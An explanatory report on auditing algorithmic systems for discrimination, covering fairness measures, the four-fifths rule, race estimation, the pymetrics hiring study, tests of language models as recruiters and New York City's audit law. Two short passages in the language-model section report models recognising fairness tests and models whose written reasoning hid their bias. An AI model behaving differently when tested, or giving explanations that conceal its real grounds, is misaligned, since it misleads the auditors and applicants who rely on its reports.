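Calibration applies to the score itself, before the lender turns it into a decision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines a score as well calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome whichever group they belong to:

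P(Y = 1 | S = s, group 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group 2), for every score s

Here Y = 1 means that the outcome happens. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require the score to equal the chance of the outcome, so that 70% of the people scored at 0.7 repay. A reviewer sorts people into score bands and compares the actual outcomes in each band, group by group.

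Calibration is meant to ensure that a score means the same thing for different groups, but even a perfectly calibrated score can ignore almost everything about a person. Suppose the lender gives every older applicant a repayment score of 0.8 and every younger applicant 0.6. Both scores are correct on average. With a cut-off of 0.7, the lender approves all the older applicants and none of the younger ones, including the 600 who would repay. Calibration also does not reveal a bad target, such as cost in the hospital algorithm.

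### The four-fifths rule

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 for hiring, promotion and similar decisions. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces the law against job discrimination. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* says to calculate each group's selection rate, divide the other rates by the highest one, and check whether any result is below 0.8.

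Suppose a résumé-screening tool recommends 240 of 400 applicants from group A and 90 of 200 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. This is below 0.8, which suggests adverse impact, meaning a gap in selection rates large and statistically reliable enough to call for scrutiny.

The ratio doesn't show whether the gap is reliable. For that, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a pooled z-test. The test starts by supposing that the tool really selects both groups at the same rate. The best estimate of that rate is the combined one, 330 of 600, or 55%. The next step is to calculate how large a gap chance would typically produce:

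standard error = √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/400 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043

z = (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ 0.043 ≈ 3.5

The observed gap of 15 points is about 3.5 times the standard error, a ratio called z. By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, which would occur by chance about 5% of the time. A z of 3.5 or more would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times.

A smaller employer uses the tool on a tenth as many people, and the tool recommends 24 of 40 from group A and 9 of 20 from group B. The impact ratio is still 0.75, but the standard error is 0.136 and z is about 1.1. Chance would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time. If the tool had recommended three more people from group B, the rates would have been equal.

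At a very large employer, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Suppose it selects 60% of 40,000 applicants from one group and 59% of 20,000 from another. Then z is about 2.4, so the gap is probably real, but the impact ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the difference substantial. A significance test alone would flag this employer and pass the small one, while the ratio alone would do the reverse.

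Bommasani and colleagues therefore require both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. The EEOC is less strict and relies mainly on the ratio, because a significance test will often miss a large, real gap when an employer selects few people. It makes an exception when the numbers are so small that hiring one different person would reverse the result. In its example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. One more Black hire in place of a white one would give Black applicants the higher rate. In such cases, the regulation (EEOC, 2024) allows agencies to look at a longer period. The small employer described earlier could do the same, and if its selection rates stayed the same until it had ten times as many applicants, z would reach 3.5.

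A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out adverse impact either. In an EEOC example, a rule against hiring people with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact. When an employer accepts nearly everyone, a reviewer should compare rejection rates too, because the ratio of selection rates stays close to 1 even if one group is rejected far more often.

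The result also depends on which decisions and which people the reviewer counts together. If an employer uses two screening stages, each with an impact ratio of 0.85, the ratio for the whole process is about 0.72. The EEOC looks at the whole process first and normally examines each stage only if the overall result shows adverse impact. Pooling different jobs can also hide a gap, as Bommasani and colleagues found with the hiring vendor pymetrics.

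Disparities affecting a combination of characteristics can be hidden in the same way. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups and selects 60 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 40 Black women. Women's selection rate is 0.82 of men's, and Black applicants' is 0.82 of white applicants', so both comparisons pass. But Black women's rate is only 0.67 of white men's. The EEOC guidance does not require employers to compare these subgroups, on the grounds that a procedure without adverse impact by race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup.

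An impact ratio of 0.75 may also reflect a difference in qualifications rather than bias. In the résumé-screening example, suppose the employer requires a driving licence, which 300 people in group A and 120 in group B have, and the tool recommends only licence holders. It then recommends 80% of the licence holders in group A and 75% of those in group B, a ratio of 0.94. The employer would still need to show that the job really requires a licence.

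The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but the calculation is useful whatever its legal status.

### Why the measures conflict

In the lending example, precision and the false negative rate are the same for both age groups, but the false positive rates are 40% and 15%. The lender could not have made all three equal by adjusting the model.

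Let p be the share of a group that would repay, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the precision (short for positive predictive value). For each applicant in the group, the model approves p × (1 − FNR) good borrowers and (1 − p) × FPR bad ones. Precision fixes the ratio of approved bad borrowers to approved good ones at (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Rearranging gives the equation in Chouldechova's article:

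FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 40% for older applicants and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 15% for younger applicants. Only the first term differs, and it depends entirely on the share of the group that would repay, called the base rate.

The lender can choose which measure to equalise, but other measures will then get worse. If it approved 40% of bad younger borrowers as well, it would make 700 loans to younger people, and only 77% of those borrowers would repay. If it equalised selection rates by approving 800 younger people, at least 200 of them would default, because only 600 of all the younger applicants would repay a loan.

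Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ between groups, a model with equal precision cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The only useful exception is a model that never approves anyone who defaults. The size of the conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are. If 78% of the younger applicants would repay, rather than 60%, the false positive rates would be 40% and about 35%, and the lender might reasonably stop worrying about the difference.

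The result helped explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white. Chouldechova re-examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims held. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If precision and false negative rates had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would, by the equation, have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black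 defendants who reoffended.

In a related result, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The score must be calibrated in each group, its average among people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must its average among people who do not.

A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Suppose good borrowers average x in both groups and bad borrowers average y. Then each group must satisfy

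p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

With base rates of 0.8 and 0.6, two different values of p have to satisfy the same equation. This is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means that every good borrower scores 1 and every bad borrower scores 0. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a loan officer's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if one of the two exceptions nearly holds.

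Calibrated scores can still produce equal error rates, although people sometimes take these results to rule that out. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration applies to the scores, while error rates apply to the decisions. Suppose the lender gives 800 older applicants a score of 0.9 and 200 a score of 0.4, and gives 700 younger applicants a score of 0.77 and 300 a score of 0.2. If those scores are correct and the lender approves everyone above 0.5, it will accept 90% of good borrowers and 40% of bad ones in both groups. Precision will still differ, at 90% for older borrowers and 77% for younger ones.

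### Which kind of equality matters

A firm usually cannot have every kind of equality, so it has to decide which one it cares about. Baumann describes this as a judgement about what kind of inequality is acceptable in a given setting, which a firm cannot make by calculation.

The case for equal selection rates is strongest when the records are least reliable. At the employer whose recruiters hired 30% of men and 15% of equally qualified women, the difference in base rates came from the recruiters' decisions. If a model copied those decisions, a measure that used them as the correct answers would show little bias, but comparing selection rates would show the gap. Some people also value equal shares of jobs or university places in themselves, even if the records are accurate.

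Kleinberg and colleagues object that equal rates are often neither feasible nor desirable, because many predictions concern real differences between groups. Doctors should not diagnose a disease equally often in two populations if it is much more common in one. Equal selection rates can also be achieved without helping anyone. The résumé-screening tool could reach an impact ratio of 1 by recommending 60 fewer people from group A, which would help nobody in group B unless they got those places. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and Baumann notes that it also applies to other measures of equality between groups.

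Supporters of equal error rates argue that two people who would both repay a loan have behaved equally well, so a lender should be equally likely to identify each as a good borrower. In criminal justice, a higher false positive rate for one group means that its innocent members are wrongly flagged more often, though they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it.

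One reply is that error rates can differ between groups even when the lender treats everyone the same way. In the lending example, more of the older defaulters may have looked like safe borrowers based on the information the lender had. To remove the gap, the lender might have to refuse an older applicant and approve a younger one with the same predicted risk, or use a less accurate model for one group. This reply is weaker if the lender could have collected better information, as it might for people with little credit history. It would be misleading to call their higher error rate a mathematical necessity when the lender could reduce it.

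Calibration has a more practical defence. If a score of 0.7 meant an 80% chance of repayment for older people and 60% for younger people, loan officers who noticed would have a reason to read the score differently for each group. Kleinberg and colleagues consider calibration clearly crucial for a risk tool, but add that it may still be important to know whether the tool fails the other conditions. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a score that gives everyone their group's average is calibrated but does not separate good borrowers from bad within the group. A reviewer should therefore also check how well the score separates them within each group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* shows that this separation can be equal across groups without any loss of calibration.

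### Matching the measure to the decision

In lending, applicants' main complaint is usually an undeserved refusal, so the false negative rate matters most. Calibration matters too, because a lender that overestimates a group's chance of repaying will give some people in that group loans they cannot afford. The selection rate is a sensible first check while the lender waits for loans to mature. If selection rates differ between groups but calibration and false negative rates do not, the gap may reflect differences in the ability to repay, and the remaining question is what caused those differences.

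In hiring, employers rarely have a good record of who would have done the job well, so selection rates and the impact ratio are the natural starting point. Chouldechova also considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions. An employer with an objective measure of performance, such as sales, can also compare precision. However, precision is calculated only from the people hired, so equal precision doesn't show how many good candidates from each group the employer turned away.

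Advertisers first have to decide whether an advert offers an opportunity or caters to a taste. For an advert about American football, Kleinberg and colleagues' condition for people who have the outcome seems right: women who want to see the advert should get the same average score as men who do, even if fewer women want to see it. For a job advert, interest is a poor reason for unequal exposure, because people cannot apply for jobs they never hear about. The reviewer should compare the share of eligible women who see the advert with the share of eligible men who do. In Lambrecht and Tucker's test on Google, the ratio of the women's share to the men's would be about 0.76 if equal numbers of each were eligible and each view reached a different person.

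Pricing often involves no yes-or-no decision, so selection and error rates may not apply. For insurance, Baumann favours sufficiency, a condition close to calibration. It requires that customers given the same prediction turn out to have the same risk, whichever group they belong to. An insurer can test this by comparing predicted with actual claims. If men and women are both predicted to claim $600 a year, but the men claim $600 on average and the women $500, the women are being charged for more risk than they carry.

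This test does not settle whether it is fair to charge a group more because its claims are higher. It also does not detect differences in markup. An insurer might correctly predict that two customers will each cost it $500, then charge one $550 and the other $650 because the second is less likely to shop around. To find this bias, a reviewer has to compare the prices paid by customers from different groups who cost the same to serve.

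## Auditing a system in use

A reviewer who has chosen a measure still has to calculate it from records that the firm kept for other purposes. Suppose a retailer screens job applicants with a vendor's tool, and its head of hiring wants to know whether the tool is biased. A sensible order of work is:

1. Define the decision. The tool's recommendation, the recruiter's choice of whom to interview and the final offer each have their own selection rates. The reviewer also fixes the dates and the version of the tool, because an update halfway through the year would mix two systems together.
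2. Obtain the outcomes by group. The count should include everyone who reached that stage, even people whose race or sex is unknown.
3. Choose the level of analysis, such as one job, one store or the whole firm. A reviewer who chooses after seeing the results can pick the level that looks best.
4. Test for a gap, using the impact ratio and the z-test.
5. Look for causes. The reviewer compares applicants with similar qualifications, then works back through the inputs, the labels and the target variable.
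6. Report the result, with the number of people behind every rate, the number of unknowns, the period, the jobs and the version.

### When nobody recorded race or sex

Many firms don't know the race of their applicants or customers. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but it also bars them from asking about it for many kinds of loans. Firms that are allowed to ask can do so separately from the decision, but some people will decline to answer.

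The usual American substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that someone belongs to each racial group from their surname and address. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the formula, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(place | race) × P(race)

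The terms on the right come from the census. Suppose a population is 20% Black and 80% white, so the odds that a random person is Black are 1 to 4. One surname is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighbourhood. For someone with that surname who lives in that neighbourhood, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

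These probabilities are fairly accurate on average, but the gaps reviewers calculate from them are usually too small. Suppose 2,000 people in one neighbourhood apply for loans. Half have the surname above, and the other half have a surname that gives a 10% probability of being Black. Both probabilities are correct, and the lender approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white ones.

| | First surname | Second surname |
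|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 300 of 600 | 50 of 100 |
| White applicants approved | 280 of 400 | 630 of 900 |
| All applicants approved | 580 of 1,000 | 680 of 1,000 |

The reviewer sees only the bottom row. A common method counts each person with the first surname as 0.6 of a Black applicant and 0.4 of a white one. The estimated approval rate for Black applicants is then (0.6 × 580 + 0.1 × 680) ÷ 700, or 59%, and the rate for white applicants is 65%. The true impact ratio is 0.71, but the estimate is 0.92 because the method counts some of each group's approvals toward the other group. Reviewers can instead assign each person to the most likely group, but the estimate can then be too high or too low.

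McCartan and colleagues checked the weighting method on voters in North Carolina, who state their race when they register. The gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the method estimated it at 24.1. In small-business lending, *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that BISG made racial gaps in approval look 43% smaller. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that study's gaps as 1.4 points with BISG and 2.3 with image-based probabilities, which are also estimates.

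The errors also follow a pattern. According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG often classifies members of minorities as white if they live in affluent neighbourhoods. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), which concerns LinkedIn members, mentions reports that BISG works less well for younger people, which matters for an audit of entry-level hiring.

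McCartan and colleagues reduce the error by comparing surnames. They assume that people who share a race, a location and other recorded characteristics have the same chance of the outcome whatever their surname. In the lending example, if b and w are the approval rates for Black and white applicants, then 0.6b + 0.4w = 0.58 and 0.1b + 0.9w = 0.68. Solving these gives the true rates, b = 50% and w = 70%. In North Carolina this approach gave a gap of 48.5 points, much closer to the truth. It can fail if the decision-maker reacts to surnames, as a recruiter reading résumés might.

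Regulators rely on such estimates despite their faults. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note that the estimates are used in US fair-lending enforcement and in Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers. Few other countries publish the necessary tables of surnames by race, so *ℓBISG* (2026) tries to use lists of names typical of each group instead.

A reviewer can also leave missing race data blank and calculate how much it could change the result. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) does this by assuming that everyone of unknown race belongs to a single group. If a tool selected 50 of 100 known members of group B and 60% of group A, the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.83. If another 20 applicants gave no race and all belonged to group B, its true rate could be from 50 ÷ 120, if none of them were selected, to 70 ÷ 120, if all were. The ratio could then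 be from 0.69 to 0.97.

### How pooling hides a gap, or creates one

Suppose an employer uses a tool for two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Second job | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Both jobs pooled | 60% | 60% | 1 |

The tool recommends group B at half group A's rate for the first job and group A at half group B's rate for the second, yet the ratio pooled across both jobs is 1. Group B's advantage in the second job does not help a member of group B who wants the first.

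Pooling jobs can also produce a gap between groups that doesn't exist in either job. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of each group's applicants for the first job and 40% for the second. If each group has 200 applicants, and 150 of group A's apply for the first job while 150 of group B's apply for the second, with the rest applying for the other job, the pooled rates are 70% for group A and 50% for group B, a ratio of 0.71.

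A safer way to combine results across jobs is to calculate each group's shortfall in each job and add up the shortfalls. A group's shortfall is the number of additional members the tool would have recommended at the better-treated group's rate. Each group in the table has a shortfall of 40, while neither group has a shortfall in the example with unequal applications.

### Four million applications through one vendor

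The best evidence on pooling comes from Bommasani and colleagues' study of the hiring vendor pymetrics. They obtained 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Earlier researchers had studied single employers, or had sent fictitious applications without seeing how employers judged them.

Applicants to pymetrics's clients played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average about 58% of applicants. Employers typically rejected the others.

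Researchers at pymetrics had pooled all the applications and found no gap that would call for scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues also found no such gap in the pooled data, where the selection rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for white applicants. They then tested each position separately.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
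| Positions with enough data | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, before correction | 75 | 136 | 46 | 17 |
| Adverse impact, after correction | 47 | 82 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of group's applications sent to the corrected positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The study's main finding is that 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The 772 exclude positions where too few applicants reported their race.

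The correction is necessary because a reviewer who runs hundreds of tests will find some gaps by luck. If a tool treated everyone alike at 772 positions, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about 39. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the p-values (the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large) from smallest to largest. With ten tests, it compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. If the five smallest are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040 and the rest exceed 0.05, the method accepts three results, whereas five would pass without the correction. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected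 figures may matter as much in law, because a regulator can investigate one position at a time.

The 25.9% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to the 82 positions, and many of those applications succeeded. The figure is easy to misread, as in the headline about "over 25% of Black applicants tainted by bias" in the Fortune article *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shortfall was 11,513 applications for Black applicants, or about 7% of all their applications, and 29,320 for Asian applicants, or about 4% of theirs.

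Some results were worse when the analysis grouped applicants by sex as well as race. Of the applications from Black women, 44% went to positions with an adverse impact on them, compared with the combination of race and sex that had the highest selection rate.

The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics aimed to remove bias from each model before using it. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics built the models, so they cannot explain the gaps. An internal reviewer could start by examining the employees each client chose as examples, since a model built to find people who play like the current staff may repeat the employer's past choices. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

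Race is missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to hide further cases, since they had to leave out positions where few applicants reported their race. But if people who withhold their race do better or worse than others in their group, the measured ratios could be wrong in either direction. The researchers also had no data on job performance, so they can't tell whether the scores predict it or whether another model would have worked as well for the employers with a smaller gap. The results also may not apply to tools that read résumés, or to pymetrics's models since 2022.

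### Rejection by every employer

When several employers use the same vendor, one person's applications may all fail for the same reason. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions received no recommendation. If each position had independently turned away 42% of applicants, the average across the data, only about 3% of people would have failed at all four. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, received no recommendation.

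Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so each new model scored the same results. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, so applying to a second firm that used it was pointless, though few people did so.

The researchers compared these results with an experiment that had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if firms decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be a feature of centralised screening. However, the experiment's designers had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Someone poorly suited to most of the jobs they want would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately and accurately. Without a measure of applicants' quality, the researchers cannot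 distinguish the effect of poor suitability from the effect of sharing a vendor.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its models, a test that would be impossible with human recruiters. They got usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Each of these applicants received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that had assessed that person. This left an average of 145 models. Applicants choosing at random from these would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A model's recommendation would still only get them considered by a recruiter.

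### Testing a system from outside

People without access to a firm's records can send it test applications. In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers applications that differ only in whether the name is typical of a particular group, then count the replies. In the experiment at 108 large US firms, employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with typically Black names. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model thousands of times at little cost.

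Because the qualifications are identical, a consistent gap must come from the name and what it suggests, which may include class as well as race. But a matched test does not show how a tool treats other differences between real groups of applicants, such as part-time work. The pymetrics models scored only how people played the games, so changing a name could not have changed a score, yet 82 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Finding that kind of gap requires a firm's own records, though a matched test is better at showing whether a name alone changes the decision.

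### What tests of language models have found

Findings differ on which groups language models favour when used as recruiters. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back candidates for real US job postings, using 24,024 pairs of profiles, one with a Black name and one with a white name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended calling back only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of all the pairs.

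Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training of the models reversed the bias, but they did not test this, and their study included only one model from the earlier period.

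The gaps can be much larger when the prompt resembles real work. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias when models were given simple prompts. When the prompts also included a company's name, text about its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, even though every prompt told the model not to discriminate. If the rates were 50% and 38%, the impact ratio would be 0.76. The models' written reasoning gave neutral explanations for these decisions, so reading it would not have revealed the bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models also favoured women when the résumés, company and prompts were Japanese.

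A model can favour women in hiring but men in pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but recommended paying her less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that varied the applicant's apparent sex and ethnic group. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8% on average.

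However, besides changing names and pronouns between those versions, the researchers described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When they gave both versions the same description, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

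Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no bias. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Ratings slightly favoured Black names, as they did in most of Gao and colleagues' later models. The study used short prompts and only 12 base profiles in each field, so it does not rule out the larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with realistic prompts.

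A fairness test can also mislead. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four identical applications under different names, it always ranked them equally and nearly always identified the request as a fairness test. It did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are weak evidence about racial bias. They therefore varied the quality of the applications within each request and balanced the names across requests. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

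Random variation can also look like bias, because a model may score the same résumé differently each time. The highest and lowest of six random scores are, on average, 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) at first compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same profile, and mistook a ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias. After correcting the comparison, they found only small effects in hiring, with white men's names scoring lowest.

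The studies used different models, prompts and outputs, so an employer cannot infer from any of them which way its own tool is biased. The employer needs to test the exact version and prompt it uses, with its real job descriptions, and check every output that affects applicants, including pay. It should also shuffle the order of candidates and run identical résumés several times to measure random variation.

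### New York City's mandatory audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the share of a group that scores above the median serves as its selection rate.

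The law sets no minimum ratio for a tool, and its audits do not cover age or disability. It applies only if the tool's output determines the decision, counts for more than any other criterion or overrules human judgement. Employers largely judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets these conditions, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), which is named after this problem, found 13 audit reports.

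By November 2024, after searching for more than a year, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. The city kept no public list. The organisations included about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools, which may have let them avoid the audit requirement.

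In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison involving race. But 83% lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% could have fallen below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

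Some audits had little to do with the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers and jobs, and reports from different companies sometimes contained identical results. The city's worked example appears to pool all the data, according to Bommasani and colleagues, so an audit of pymetrics could have followed it and reported the reassuring pooled ratios. When historical data are too scarce, auditors may use test data, and one audit filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator.

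The median rule can also miss a disparity at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 52 of 100 applicants from group A and 48 of 100 from group B score above the median, so group B's rate is 0.92 times group A's. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them come from group A and six from group B, group B's interview rate is 0.43 times group A's.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find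 violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Employers that break the law face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

New York's experience is therefore evidence about a weakly enforced duty to publish, and stricter supervision may work better. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews about US lending, found that regulators' examinations were the main reason lenders worked on compliance. Lenders had some basic checks for discrimination that firms in other fields mostly lacked, although lenders' testing methods varied widely.

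## Working out the harm to customers and applicants

An audit can show that a tool treats two groups differently, but not whether the tool makes anyone worse off. That depends on what the firm would have used instead. People may be better off than they would have been under the firm's old process, but worse off than they would have been with a better tool.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans, and all of them would repay.

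| Loans approved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers, before the tool | 700 | 500 |
| The tool in use | 850 | 600 |
| A better tool at the same cost | 850 | 750 |

The tool gives group B 100 more loans than the loan officers did, but 150 fewer than the better tool would. Both groups get more loans than they did from the loan officers, but the gap between them has grown from 200 loans to 250. The vendor, a regulator and a refused applicant could each correctly cite a different one of these figures.

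Group totals also hide harm to individuals. The tool might refuse 80 of the 500 members of group B whom the officers would have approved, and approve 180 whom they would have refused. Group B gains 100 loans overall, but 80 people are worse off. The lender can count these people by running the tool in the background for a few months while the officers still make the decisions.

The right comparison depends on what the reviewer has to decide. To decide whether to switch the tool off, the reviewer should compare it with whatever would replace it, probably the loan officers. To decide whether the firm could have done better, the reviewer should compare it with the best tool the firm could have used. US lawyers call such a tool a less discriminatory alternative if it serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap between groups.

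Research on biased tools often fails to compare them with the process they replaced. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that five leading language models favoured women and put Black men at a disadvantage when scoring equally qualified applicants. This result shows bias in the models, but no human recruiters scored the same applicants, so it cannot show whether Black men would do better if employers stopped using the models.

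### Mortgage rates for borrowers with the same risk

Lenders charge more for riskier loans, so it is hard to tell whether two borrowers paid different rates for a good reason. It is easier with many US mortgages, because they are either guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), or insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The lender pays a set charge for this protection and bears little of the loss if the borrower defaults. If the charge is the same for two borrowers but one pays a higher interest rate, default risk does not explain the difference.

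Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used this reasoning in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* to compare borrowers of equal risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates on both kinds of loan, particularly in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. The researchers estimated that this cost minority borrowers over $450 million a year.

The extra cost to each borrower is modest. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, estimated the gap at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for mortgages to buy a home and 3.6 for refinancing. On a $250,000 loan, 7.9 basis points come to about $198 in the first year.

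The study also compared online lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, with traditional ones. In the 2019 version, the gap was 40% lower at online lenders. In the published article, the gap on GSE loans was similar at both types of lender. It was smaller at online lenders only on FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Taking the loan officer out of the process therefore did not reliably remove the markup. A pricing algorithm could produce one without using race, for example by charging more to people who are unlikely to compare offers. Borrowers also choose their lender, so the study compared different people under the two systems.

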